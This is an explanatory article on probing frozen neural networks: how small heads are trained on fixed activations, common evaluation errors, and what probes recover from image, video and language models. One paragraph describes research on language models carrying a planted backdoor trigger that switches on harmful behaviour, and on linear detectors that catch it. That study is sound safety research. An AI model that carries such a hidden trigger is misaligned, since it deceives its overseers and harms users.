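# Probes on frozen networks: what a small head on a fixed backbone can recover, and when it reports the backbone's own uncertainty

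## A small head on a network that is not retrained

A trained neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which feed the next layer. The activations often carry information that the final output omits. A second, much smaller model trained on the activations can recover this information with little compute. The large network is the backbone. It is frozen, which means its weights don't change while the small model, the head, trains. A head used to measure what the activations contain is called a probe.

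Researchers attach heads to language models, image models, and models of proteins and brain recordings. They can train a head to predict anything they have labels for, such as the part of speech of a word, the distance of an object in a photograph, whether an email is spam, or whether a language model is about to answer a question wrongly. A head that predicts wrong answers gives the network a confidence score it lacked, but that score may reflect only the difficulty of the question rather than the backbone's own uncertainty.

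### The training problem

Let φ(x) be the representation, the vector of activations that the backbone computes for input x at a chosen layer. The head is a function g_w with adjustable weights w, and it maps φ(x) to a prediction of a label z. Given labelled examples (x₁, z₁), …, (xₙ, zₙ), training looks for the w that minimises

Σᵢ L(g_w(φ(xᵢ)), zᵢ)

where the loss L is usually cross-entropy for categories and squared error for quantities. Most studies add a penalty on large weights. Only w varies. In ordinary training the error signal travels back through every layer and adjusts all of them; here it stops at the head. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, recommend an instruction that blocks the gradient, or simply keeping the two sets of parameters apart.

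The head's labels can be unrelated to the backbone's original task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses the example of a backbone trained to judge the sentiment of a text and a head that predicts parts of speech. The head's score then depends on both the backbone's dataset and the head's own.

The simplest head for a yes-or-no label is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the sum (the logit) into a probability with the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For example, if the representation is φ = (2, −1), the weights are w = (0.8, 0.5), and b = −0.3, then the logit is 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0.3 = 0.8. The probability of "yes" is σ(0.8) = 0.69, or 69%. If "yes" is correct, the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and its gradient with respect to w is (0.69 − 1) × φ = (−0.62, 0.31). One step of size 0.1 against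 the gradient changes w to (0.862, 0.469) and b to −0.269 but leaves φ unchanged, and the probability rises to 73%.

Training a linear head with cross-entropy loss is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, but it still has to run until it converges. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained probes to tell which of two replies a person had preferred. An outside reviewer of the draft found that three of the four fits had stopped at an iteration cap. Their results depended on the number of processor threads.

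### From stored activations to a held-out test

Since the backbone does not change, φ(x) is fixed for each x, and one pass over the labelled inputs is enough to compute it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) stores the activations of 600 prompts at 36 layers, with 2,560 numbers for each prompt and layer, or about 55 million in total. Every later fit uses the stored file.

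A language model produces one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so anyone training a probe must choose which layer and tokens to read. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave language models chains of arithmetic in which an earlier step was sometimes wrong, and trained probes to detect the error. At every layer, they fitted one probe on the last token's vector and another on the average over all tokens. The best layer was 39% of the way through one model and 64% of the way through another, so no single depth is best for every model. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics or programming problem before it had written anything. They searched over the layer, the penalty strength and the token position, which they chose from the last few tokens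 of the fixed markers that surround a user's message. Both groups compared the options by five-fold cross-validation, which fits a probe on four fifths of the data, scores it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has been used for scoring.

Each of these choices is also fitted to the data. If someone tries 36 layers and reports the best layer's score on the same examples used to choose it, that score will be too high. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) therefore chooses the layer on validation data before looking at any test results. This risk is greatest when there are few examples. The probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so it can fit the training data perfectly even if there is no signal. The study chooses the penalty by nested cross-validation. It also shuffles the labels and reruns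 the whole procedure 200 times per layer to see what scores result when the labels are meaningless.

Differences in scale between activations can also spoil a test. The penalty treats all weights alike, so activations on a larger scale dominate unless the experimenter first rescales every dimension. The rescaling has to come from the training data alone, and it is part of the head. *Temporal Preference Concepts* saves it with each probe and applies it again to new data.

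The most common serious mistake is to split related examples between the training and test sets. Kirin's first version reported that a linear probe picked the preferred reply 84.5% of the time. Its data held two rows for each pair of replies, the difference between their representations and the same difference with the sign reversed, and a random split often put one row in training and the other in the test set. A probe that has fitted one of these rows will also get the other right. The corrected version, which splits by pair and also fixes a fault in how long conversations were truncated, reports 61.5%. Leakage can also push a score well below chance, so a very low result deserves as much suspicion as one that looks too good. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses near-identical pairs with opposite labels, so a probe that memorizes one row tends to get its partner wrong.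 Accuracy at one layer was 0.244 under a random split and 0.56 after splitting by example.

The remedy is to hold out whole groups of related examples. Goel and colleagues built several variants of each arithmetic problem, so the group is the original problem. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studies a model that predicts protein structure. Each example is one residue in a chain, and the group is the protein.

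### Linear, multilayer and attentive heads

A linear head for several classes has one row of weights per class, and the softmax function turns the resulting logits into probabilities that sum to one. It can succeed only where flat boundaries separate the classes. A multilayer head, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds one or more nonlinear layers between the backbone and the logits, so it can learn curved boundaries. But it can also learn to compute something the backbone did not, or memorise the training set, so researchers disagree about how much its accuracy shows about the backbone.

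Extra capacity in the head does not reliably improve accuracy. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared linear and multilayer heads on the same activations, scoring them by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, set to reason at length about mathematics, the multilayer head scored 0.76 and the linear head 0.64. On Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model, the multilayer head scored 0.56 and the linear head 0.91. That model solved only 14% of its tasks, so the multilayer head may have done poorly because it had too few successes to learn from.

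Linear and multilayer heads take a single vector, but a transformer produces many. These are usually reduced to one by taking the last token's vector, the average, or the largest value in each dimension. In an average, the background can obscure a small object. An attentive head instead learns how to weight the vectors. In the simplest form, which *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses for images, the head has one learned query vector. It takes the dot product of the query with each patch's vector, turns these scores into weights by softmax, and classifies the weighted sum. If three patches score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, whereas averaging would give each a third. For text, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, write the probe's score as softmax(Aθ_q)ᵀAθ_v,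 where A holds one row of activations per token, θ_q sets the weights, and θ_v acts as the weight vector of a linear probe.

How much the weighting helps depends on how the backbone was trained. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) explains that models trained to fill in masked patches spread their information over the patches, so a linear probe on one summary vector understates how much they encode. For V-JEPA, a family of video models, *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) cites a 17% gain from attentive pooling on a standard action-recognition benchmark.

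### AUROC, calibration error and R²

Accuracy depends on a threshold and on how common each class is. AUROC depends on neither. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative cases score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive case scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

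Dividing every score by ten would not change AUROC, so AUROC cannot show whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures this. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and observed accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose a head makes five predictions at 0.9 confidence and five at 0.6, and gets three right in each group. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so ECE is 0.15. A head can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Many studies give the rarer class extra weight in training, which shifts the predicted probabilities. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* does this and presents its score as a measure of ranking, not of calibrated classification.

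When the target is a quantity, the usual score is R², which is one minus the ratio of the head's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the head predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, its squared error is 0.5, guessing the mean gives 2, and R² is 0.75. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) computes R² on held-out data, where it is negative if the head does worse than guessing the mean.

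### Fine-tuning, LoRA and the need to refit

The main alternative is fine-tuning, which continues to train the backbone. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrices and adds to each selected one the product of two thin, trained matrices. It trains few weights, but it still changes the activations and therefore the network's behaviour. A separate head leaves the backbone's outputs unchanged, provided the backbone runs in evaluation mode, as in *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026). In training mode, some layers, such as batch normalisation, update internal averages even when no gradient reaches them.

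The drawback of freezing the backbone is that the head cannot improve the representation it receives. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), the best linear probe on a frozen encoder detected abnormal kidneys with an AUROC of 0.605, against 0.840 for the same encoder after fine-tuning. Part of the gap may come from the probe rather than from freezing, because the probe averaged each feature map into one vector before classifying. *Attention, Please!* finds that combining an attentive head with LoRA fine-tuning beats either alone, though the backbone is then no longer frozen.

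A head is fitted to one version of its backbone. Further training changes the directions in which the activations encode a property, but the head's weights still match the old directions. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a language model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The score of a probe fitted at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that refitting recovers most of the loss. The loss also depends on the position the probe reads within a model. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes carried over better at the positions of the text being judged than at the position where the model forms its answer.

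Some heads still work after the backbone is updated, but there is no way to know which without testing them again. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained a head on an early checkpoint of a language model and still got an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final one. The paper infers that the link between activations and correct answers is an invariant property of the architecture. That inference is too strong, because all the checkpoints in each test come from the same model's training.

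### History

Belinkov's survey traces the practice to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same in 2016 with the internal states of a translation network. That year Alain and Bengio proposed the idea for image networks and called their classifiers "probes", comparing them to thermometers placed at many points at once. On ResNet-50, a 2015 image classifier, their probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, and almost every block improved on the one before, although the training objective does not require this. By 2021 many studies had used probes, and Belinkov reviewed them along with the doubts raised about their controls and causal claims.

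### Measuring a representation and adding an output

The early studies used the head to measure the backbone, and concluded that a head of a given type can recover a particular property from a particular layer. Much recent work uses the head's output directly, as a spam filter, a warning signal or a confidence score, and draws conclusions about how well the combined system performs. The fitting procedure is the same for both, so it is easy to confuse the two kinds of claim.

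A weak head is an advantage when measuring what a representation contains, because the head itself can contribute less to the result. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk note that a learned probe's score always reflects both the probe and the representation. Someone adding an output to the network can use whatever head works best, but has to show that it works on the inputs it will receive in deployment and that it outperforms alternatives that need fewer resources.

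*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tests probes that can serve as an added output or as a measurement. Five language models, asked yes or no whether a piece of code was vulnerable, answered correctly 49% to 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Probes on the same models' activations reached 72% to 77%. As an added output, the probes clearly improve on the models' answers, at least for code from the dataset used to train the probes. As a measurement, they show that the activations contain something that correlates with vulnerability, but not that the models recognise vulnerable code and fail to say so.

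Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on language models with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. A simple linear detector identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. This is enough for a safety filter, but it doesn't explain how the backdoor works, and Barez and colleagues list judging a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of probing.

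## What frozen representations have been found to contain

Probes on frozen networks have recovered the species of an animal, the direction of an action, the subject of a sentence and the state of a board game. Some of these results look less impressive when compared with a simple method that doesn't use the network.

### Objects, species and scene layout in images

Most new image encoders learn without labels. MAE learns to predict the pixels of hidden patches, and I-JEPA learns to predict a network's representation of those patches. DINO learns to produce matching outputs for different views of the same image. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bootleg, which predicts representations from several layers at once, and compares it with these three methods. The researchers froze each encoder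 and trained a linear head and an attentive head on its output. The table gives accuracy in percent for encoders of one size (ViT-B), all trained on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 object categories, and iNaturalist 2021 has 10,000 species.

| Encoder | ImageNet, linear | ImageNet, attentive | iNaturalist, linear | iNaturalist, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 67.2 | 76.0 | 43.3 | 70.7 |
| I-JEPA | 67.0 | 72.4 | 41.4 | 63.0 |
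| DINO | 77.5 | 77.7 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| Bootleg | 76.7 | 79.2 | 58.3 | 74.2 |

DINO beats MAE by 20 points at identifying species when the head is linear, but MAE is slightly ahead when the head is attentive. The linear head received only the patch average or a single summary vector, whichever scored higher, so it missed much of the information that MAE spreads across its patches.

The ranking also depends on the property being probed. On tasks with ordinary photographs, linear probes averaged 69.4% on DINO and 54.3% on MAE. On tasks about geometry and spatial reasoning in synthetic images, MAE led 42.2% to 39.0%. To test scene layout, a simple decoder labels every pixel, and the score is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their union. On the ADE20K dataset, MAE scored 24.7%, DINO 27.1% and Bootleg 30.9%. DINOv2, which was trained on a far larger image collection and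 uses smaller patches, reached 42.8%, so training method may matter less than scale.

Some properties are hard to recover from any of these encoders. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 linear probes on image and language models. On a 307-million-parameter version of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, a probe on the final layer classified flowers with 99.7% accuracy. On RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, the final-layer probe reached 5.1%, and a probe at the best location in the network reached only 10.0%. The information may be missing, or present in a form that a linear head can't extract.

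### Actions and the direction of time in video

Changing the head can erase a 20-point gap, so a comparison between encoders with different heads is weak evidence about the encoders. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, therefore used one attentive head design for every video encoder. The head has two layers and 15.9 million weights, about 5% of the roughly 300 million in each encoder. They also used the same training clips, training schedule and stopping rule throughout.

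The table shows accuracy on two datasets. Something-Something v2 has 174 classes of hand-object interaction, such as pushing something left or right, and EGTEA Gaze+ has 106 kitchen actions filmed from the cook's viewpoint.

| Encoder | What it learned to do | Something-Something v2 | EGTEA Gaze+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Predict representations of hidden regions | 71.8% | 81.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Same | 70.1% | 77.6% |
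| V-JEPA 1 | Same, with an eleventh of the clips | 70.3% | 68.6% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Fill in hidden pixels | 51.8% | 59.3% |
| VideoPrism | Match videos to text, then predict masked content | 29.9% | 41.5% |

A smaller VideoMAE model fine-tuned end to end on Something-Something v2 reaches 70.6%, about the same as the frozen V-JEPA encoders.

Head size can't explain the differences between the encoders' scores, because it was the same for all of them, but the head may still suit some encoders better than others. The encoders also differ in image resolution, clip length and training data, so Alrasheed and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of the training objective. They could check only V-JEPA 1's score against a published figure. It reached 70.3% in their study and 69.5% in its own paper. They couldn't check VideoPrism's very low score this way, and a fault in how they prepared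 its inputs could have contributed to it.

A second test replaced the classification head with a small predictor and a planner that controlled a simulated robot arm. With corrupted or partly hidden video, the arm completed 83 of 180 attempts using V-JEPA 2.1, 12 using VideoPrism and 1 using VideoMAEv2. V-JEPA's advantage therefore doesn't depend on the attentive head, though a fault in the input would affect both tests.

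Much of the difference between the encoders is in how well probes can recover the direction of events. Alrasheed and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish 17 pairs of actions with the same object and opposite directions, such as opening and closing a fridge. Accuracy was 63% to 68% on the three V-JEPA encoders, 61% on VideoPrism and 57% on VideoMAEv2, compared with 50% for guessing. On a broader set of 21 actions, VideoMAEv2 was close behind V-JEPA 2, at 79.2% against 80.3%. VideoMAEv2 did especially well at separating actions that differ only in the object, such as taking a plate and taking a cup.

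The study also found that a very small change to a representation can remove the property of interest. When the experimenters blanked out random blocks of video, VideoPrism's representations kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 to the originals (1 means the same direction), but the head's accuracy fell to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1's representations changed more, though its head still got 46.1% right.

### Subject, verb and object

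"The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so a representation that distinguishes them has to encode more than a list of words. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, generated 29,645 sentences of this form from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They trained linear probes on the single vector that a frozen model outputs for each sentence. On ModernBERT, a text encoder, the probes identified the subject in 99.3% of unseen sentences, the verb in 100% and the object in 96.5%. Random guessing would be correct 1.3% of the time for each noun and 20% for the verb.

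A probe that could tell which two occupations occur, but not which is the subject, would be right about half the time, so the vector must also contain information that distinguishes the subject. Word position would be enough, because the subject is always the second word and a rule that looks up that word would score 100%. The result therefore shows that words and their positions survive compression into one vector, but not that the model analysed the grammar.

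Zhang and McCoy then asked how the vector combines words with roles. Their hypothesis is that each word has a vector f (the filler), each position has a vector r (the role), and the sentence is the sum of their products:

E = f_subject r_subjectᵀ + f_verb r_verbᵀ + f_object r_objectᵀ

Each product is a matrix. To recover the subject, we multiply E by a vector u chosen so that u · r_subject = 1 and u · r = 0 for the other roles. For example, suppose we leave out the verb and set actor = (1, 2), chef = (3, 0), r_subject = (1, 0) and r_object = (1, 1). Then E has the rows (4, 3) and (2, 0), and multiplying it by u = (1, −1) gives (1, 2), which is "actor". Adding the two word vectors without roles would give (4, 2) whichever word was the subject.

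To test this on a frozen model, they fitted the fillers, the roles and a linear map W with offset b so that W vec(E) + b, where vec(E) is E written out as one long list, came as close as possible to the model's own vector h. The fit explained at least 90% of the variation in h for three embedding models, which produce vectors for whole sentences. It explained 64% to 74% for three generative language models, whose vectors were read from the final layer at the closing full stop. They then built a probe from the fitted parts instead of training one directly. The probe approximately inverts W to estimate E from h, multiplies the estimate by u, and compares the result with every word's filler.

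On ModernBERT, the constructed probes scored 89.6% for the subject, 98.0% for the verb and 91.5% for the object. On EmbeddingGemma, a Google embedding model, every probe, trained or constructed, scored at least 99.8%. These results suggest that the subject and object probes use the same word vectors and differ only in the role they extract, which separately trained probes can't show. Constructing the probes still requires labels, because the fitting step uses each sentence's subject, verb and object. All the evidence comes from one sentence template.

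### Yes-or-no questions in seven languages

A simple baseline can beat the probe. In *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, Kokot and Poelman (2025) trained probes to separate yes-or-no questions from questions with words like "who" or "what". Their backbone was Glot500-m, a 12-layer encoder that covers 511 languages, and their head was a two-layer MLP on the average of the token vectors. The two baselines were a linear classifier and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Both used only TF-IDF, which counts the word pieces in a sentence and gives less weight to common ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

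| Language | Word counts, linear | Word counts, XGBoost | Best probe (layer) | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 90.9 | 97.4 | 85.7 (2) | 74.1 |
| English | 83.6 | 80.9 | 97.3 (5) | 91.8 |
| Finnish | 84.5 | 87.2 | 94.5 (5) | 92.3 |
| Indonesian | 67.3 | 65.5 | 80.9 (6) | 73.6 |
| Japanese | 64.1 | 64.1 | 82.6 (10) | 88.0 |
| Korean | 66.3 | 73.6 | 76.4 (9) | 91.1 |
| Russian | 86.4 | 77.2 | 97.3 (11) | 96.4 |

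In Arabic, the particle "hal" marks a yes-or-no question, so counting words is nearly enough, and the probe did 11.7 points worse than XGBoost. English marks such questions by word order. "Is" occurs in both "Is it raining?" and "What is it?", and word counts don't record its position. The probe beat the better baseline by 13.7 points in English. A question particle doesn't always favour word counts, since Russian has one too and the probe came out 10.9 points ahead there.

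The paper's table shows probe leads of more than ten points in Indonesian and Russian, although its discussion groups both with Arabic as languages where the network adds little. The 2.8-point lead in Korean is much weaker evidence, because each language has only about 900 to 1,400 questions and 15% of them form the test set. Fine-tuning did worse than the probe in five of the seven languages, possibly because there were so few examples.

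A probe in the study also predicted the depth of each sentence's syntax tree, the diagram of which words depend on which. The probe's squared error was 0.002 and the word-count baseline's was 0.013. But each error is from that method's best language, Korean for the probe and English for the baseline, so these numbers don't show that the probe was better.

### Othello boards and the limits of linear probes

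The best-known example of a hidden property is the board state in OthelloGPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves without ever showing it a board. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the model has 8 layers and 25.3 million parameters and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Moves in Othello flip the opponent's discs, so working out the board requires more than remembering where discs were placed. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the original two-layer probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained copy of the network, while linear probes did little better than chance.

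In 2023 Nanda and colleagues changed the labels for the board from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of linear probes then rose from between 62% and 75% to 99%. The lower accuracy had looked like evidence that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form.

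A small nonlinear probe can work out whether a disc is black or white from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe computes am + ct + b, with constants a, b and c, and must give a positive result for black and a negative one for white. Its results for the two black cases, where (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), add up to 2b, so b must be positive. Its results for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2b, so b must be negative, which is a contradiction. The failure of the first linear probes therefore showed only that they had the wrong labels for a linear test.

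*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the experiment on the released model. With black and white labels, a nonlinear probe scored 0.892 and a linear one 0.745. With "mine" and "theirs" labels, they scored 0.985 and 0.986. The study also estimated that predicting the black and white labels from where players placed discs, ignoring flips, would score about 0.80, which is higher than the linear probe's score. The evidence that the model tracks the board is strongest for the "mine" and "theirs" labels.

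*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises two further supporting findings: changing the activations along the probe's directions changes the model's behaviour, and even one-layer models contain a linear board representation.

A linear probe can also fail to recover information that the network uses. Zhang and McCoy trained a GRU, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, to repeat six numbers in reverse order. Its nonlinear decoder reproduced every test sequence correctly from the final state, but a linear probe on the same state identified the first number only 58.7% of the time. The state must contain all six numbers, so the other 41.3% of cases are failures of the probe.

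Lee and colleagues list many properties that linear methods recover from language models, including the sentiment of a film review, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, however, the days of the week lie on a circle. A probe that predicts a single number from 1 to 7 does badly because day 7 is next to day 1, but two linear outputs for the position on the circle would work. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear representation for pairs that often appear together in text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

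### Which layers are easiest to read

Alain and Bengio's probes became more accurate at almost every successive layer, but their backbone was an image classifier, trained for one task. In general-purpose models, the best layer is often earlier. In the nine language models that Odonnat and colleagues tested (1 to 12 billion parameters), the best layer for classifying text was 50% to 70% of the way through. For image encoders, the best layer was most often the last, but it was earlier when the test images were blurred or noisy. A control experiment suggests that this shift comes from the mismatch between the test images and the encoder's training data. When the mismatch was large, middle layers were best, but after the encoder was fine-tuned on those images, accuracy rose steadily to the last layer.

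A probe's score also depends on where inside a layer it reads. Each transformer layer contains several steps, and most studies read only the layer's output. Odonnat and colleagues also read the normalised vector that enters the second half of the layer. On Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 57.6% at the final output, 58.3% at the output of the layer 60% of the way through, and 61.1% at that layer's normalised vector. Normalisation mostly rescales each token's vector, so part of this gain may come from better-scaled inputs to the probe rather than additional information.

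In another 2026 study, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the input token at each position. Accuracy was high in the first layers, lowest around the middle, and partly recovered later. Scores on tasks that depend on meaning also dipped at about 40% to 60% depth, and usually peaked in the last few layers. These results fit poorly with the advice to read the middle layers. Both studies used Llama and Gemma models and tasks from the same family of benchmarks, so their results probably differ because they chose different tasks and read different vectors.

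Different properties also have different profiles within one model:

- **Code.** In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), probes for what a program does peaked at 50% to 60% depth in CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. The programming language was readable at almost every layer.
- **Word meaning.** *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the meaning of a word in context was clearest at layers 6 to 8 of 32 in Llama-2. In encoder models, later layers usually carry more of this information.
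- **Motion.** In two video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that the magnitude of motion was readable early, but its direction became linearly readable only after a sharp change in the middle of the network.

The motion study also found that information about whether an event is physically possible peaked after the middle of the network and weakened towards the output. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found a similar rise but not always a decline. On MVP, a benchmark of paired videos, probes on V-JEPA 2 scored 51.6% a quarter of the way through the network and 86.3% at the final layer.

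In 2019 Tenney and colleagues trained probes on BERT, an early text encoder, to predict the links between parts of a sentence. They found syntax in the early layers and meaning in the later ones, which is the order in which a traditional language-processing program handles them. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes two later challenges to this finding. A 2022 study argued that such layer effects may be artefacts of word position and training dynamics, and a 2024 study found grammatical features spread throughout GPT-2, in a pattern that varied with the complexity of the sentence. Kokot and Poelman's results also fit poorly with a fixed order, because within a single model the best layer for the same distinction between questions ranged from 2 in Arabic to 11 in Russian.

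## What a head's accuracy shows about the representation

Suppose a probe correctly names the part of speech of 97% of the words in unseen sentences. That result could support four claims about the backbone, roughly in order of strength:

- Presence: the representation contains information about parts of speech.
- Usability: a given kind of head, such as a linear one, can extract that information.
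- Share: parts of speech account for much of the variation in the representation.
- Reliance: the backbone uses the information to produce its own output.

High accuracy on held-out data is good evidence that the representation contains the information and that heads like the one tested can use it. It is weak evidence for the other two claims, which need their own tests.

### Presence

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a label Z and a representation φ(X), it is

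I(Z; φ(X)) = H(Z) − H(Z | φ(X))

where H(Z) is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits it takes to state it, and H(Z | φ(X)) is the average number still needed by someone who knows the representation. A head's expected cross-entropy loss, in bits, can't be lower than H(Z | φ(X)). Subtracting the held-out loss from H(Z) therefore gives an estimated lower bound on the information in the representation.

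*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) reports this bound for BERT in eleven languages. In English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the probe's loss was 0.23 bits. BERT's vectors therefore contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag, or 94% of its entropy.

This sounds impressive, but the sentence already contained the information. The data-processing inequality states that

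I(Z; φ(X)) ≤ I(Z; X)

because the backbone computes φ(X) from X and nothing else. It can preserve information about Z or lose it, but can't add any. Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT loses none. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, which is almost certain when the vectors are lists of real numbers, then the vectors determine the sentence and contain exactly as much information as it does. Presence is then true of every property of the sentence before anyone trains a probe. It's also true of an untrained network, as long as different sentences still produce different vectors.

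The measurements show that heads trained on a finite dataset did not extract everything the vectors contained. BERT's vector for a word determines which word it is, so a perfect head on BERT could never do worse than a perfect head on fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. But in Basque the loss was 0.36 bits on BERT and 0.29 on fastText, and BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages.

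### Usability by a given kind of head

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of an intercepted message in code. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone who can't. Their alternative measure, V-information, depends on V, the set of predictors that the reader is allowed to use:

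H_V(Z | φ) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(z | φ(x)) that any predictor f in V can achieve

H_V(Z) = the same for predictors in V that ignore the input

I_V(φ → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | φ)

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with squared error, V-information equals the best linear probe's R² times the variance of the target, so that R² is a measure of V-information.

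Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase as a network processes its input. In the Othello example, a disc's colour was the product m × t, where m is 1 or −1 depending on whose disc it is and t is 1 or −1 depending on whose turn it is. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and the representation is (m, t). The representation determines the colour, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe can do no better than answer 50% every time, so the V-information for linear probes is 0. If the next layer outputs (m, t, m × t), the mutual information is still 1 bit, but a linear probe can now read the colour from the third number, so the V-information rises to 1 bit.

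This gives a precise meaning to the idea that a backbone makes information easier to read. The backbone's contribution is the V-information in φ(X) minus the V-information in X, for the same V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, which counts only the usable information that another variable doesn't already provide. For example, to estimate what the representation adds to word counts, one would compare a head that receives only the word counts with a head that receives both.

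Xu and colleagues prove that V-information can be estimated from a limited sample when V is simple enough. The error typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. With a very flexible V, the estimate can be far off because the head overfits.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible head can score well by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure this ability in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and uses that tag wherever the word occurs, so the head has to learn the tags word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

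The heads were tested on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, on sentences outside the training set.

| Head | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer head gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a multilayer head did slightly better on random rules than on the real ones (93.0% against 92.3%). Dropout, the most common way to limit such heads, did not reliably improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

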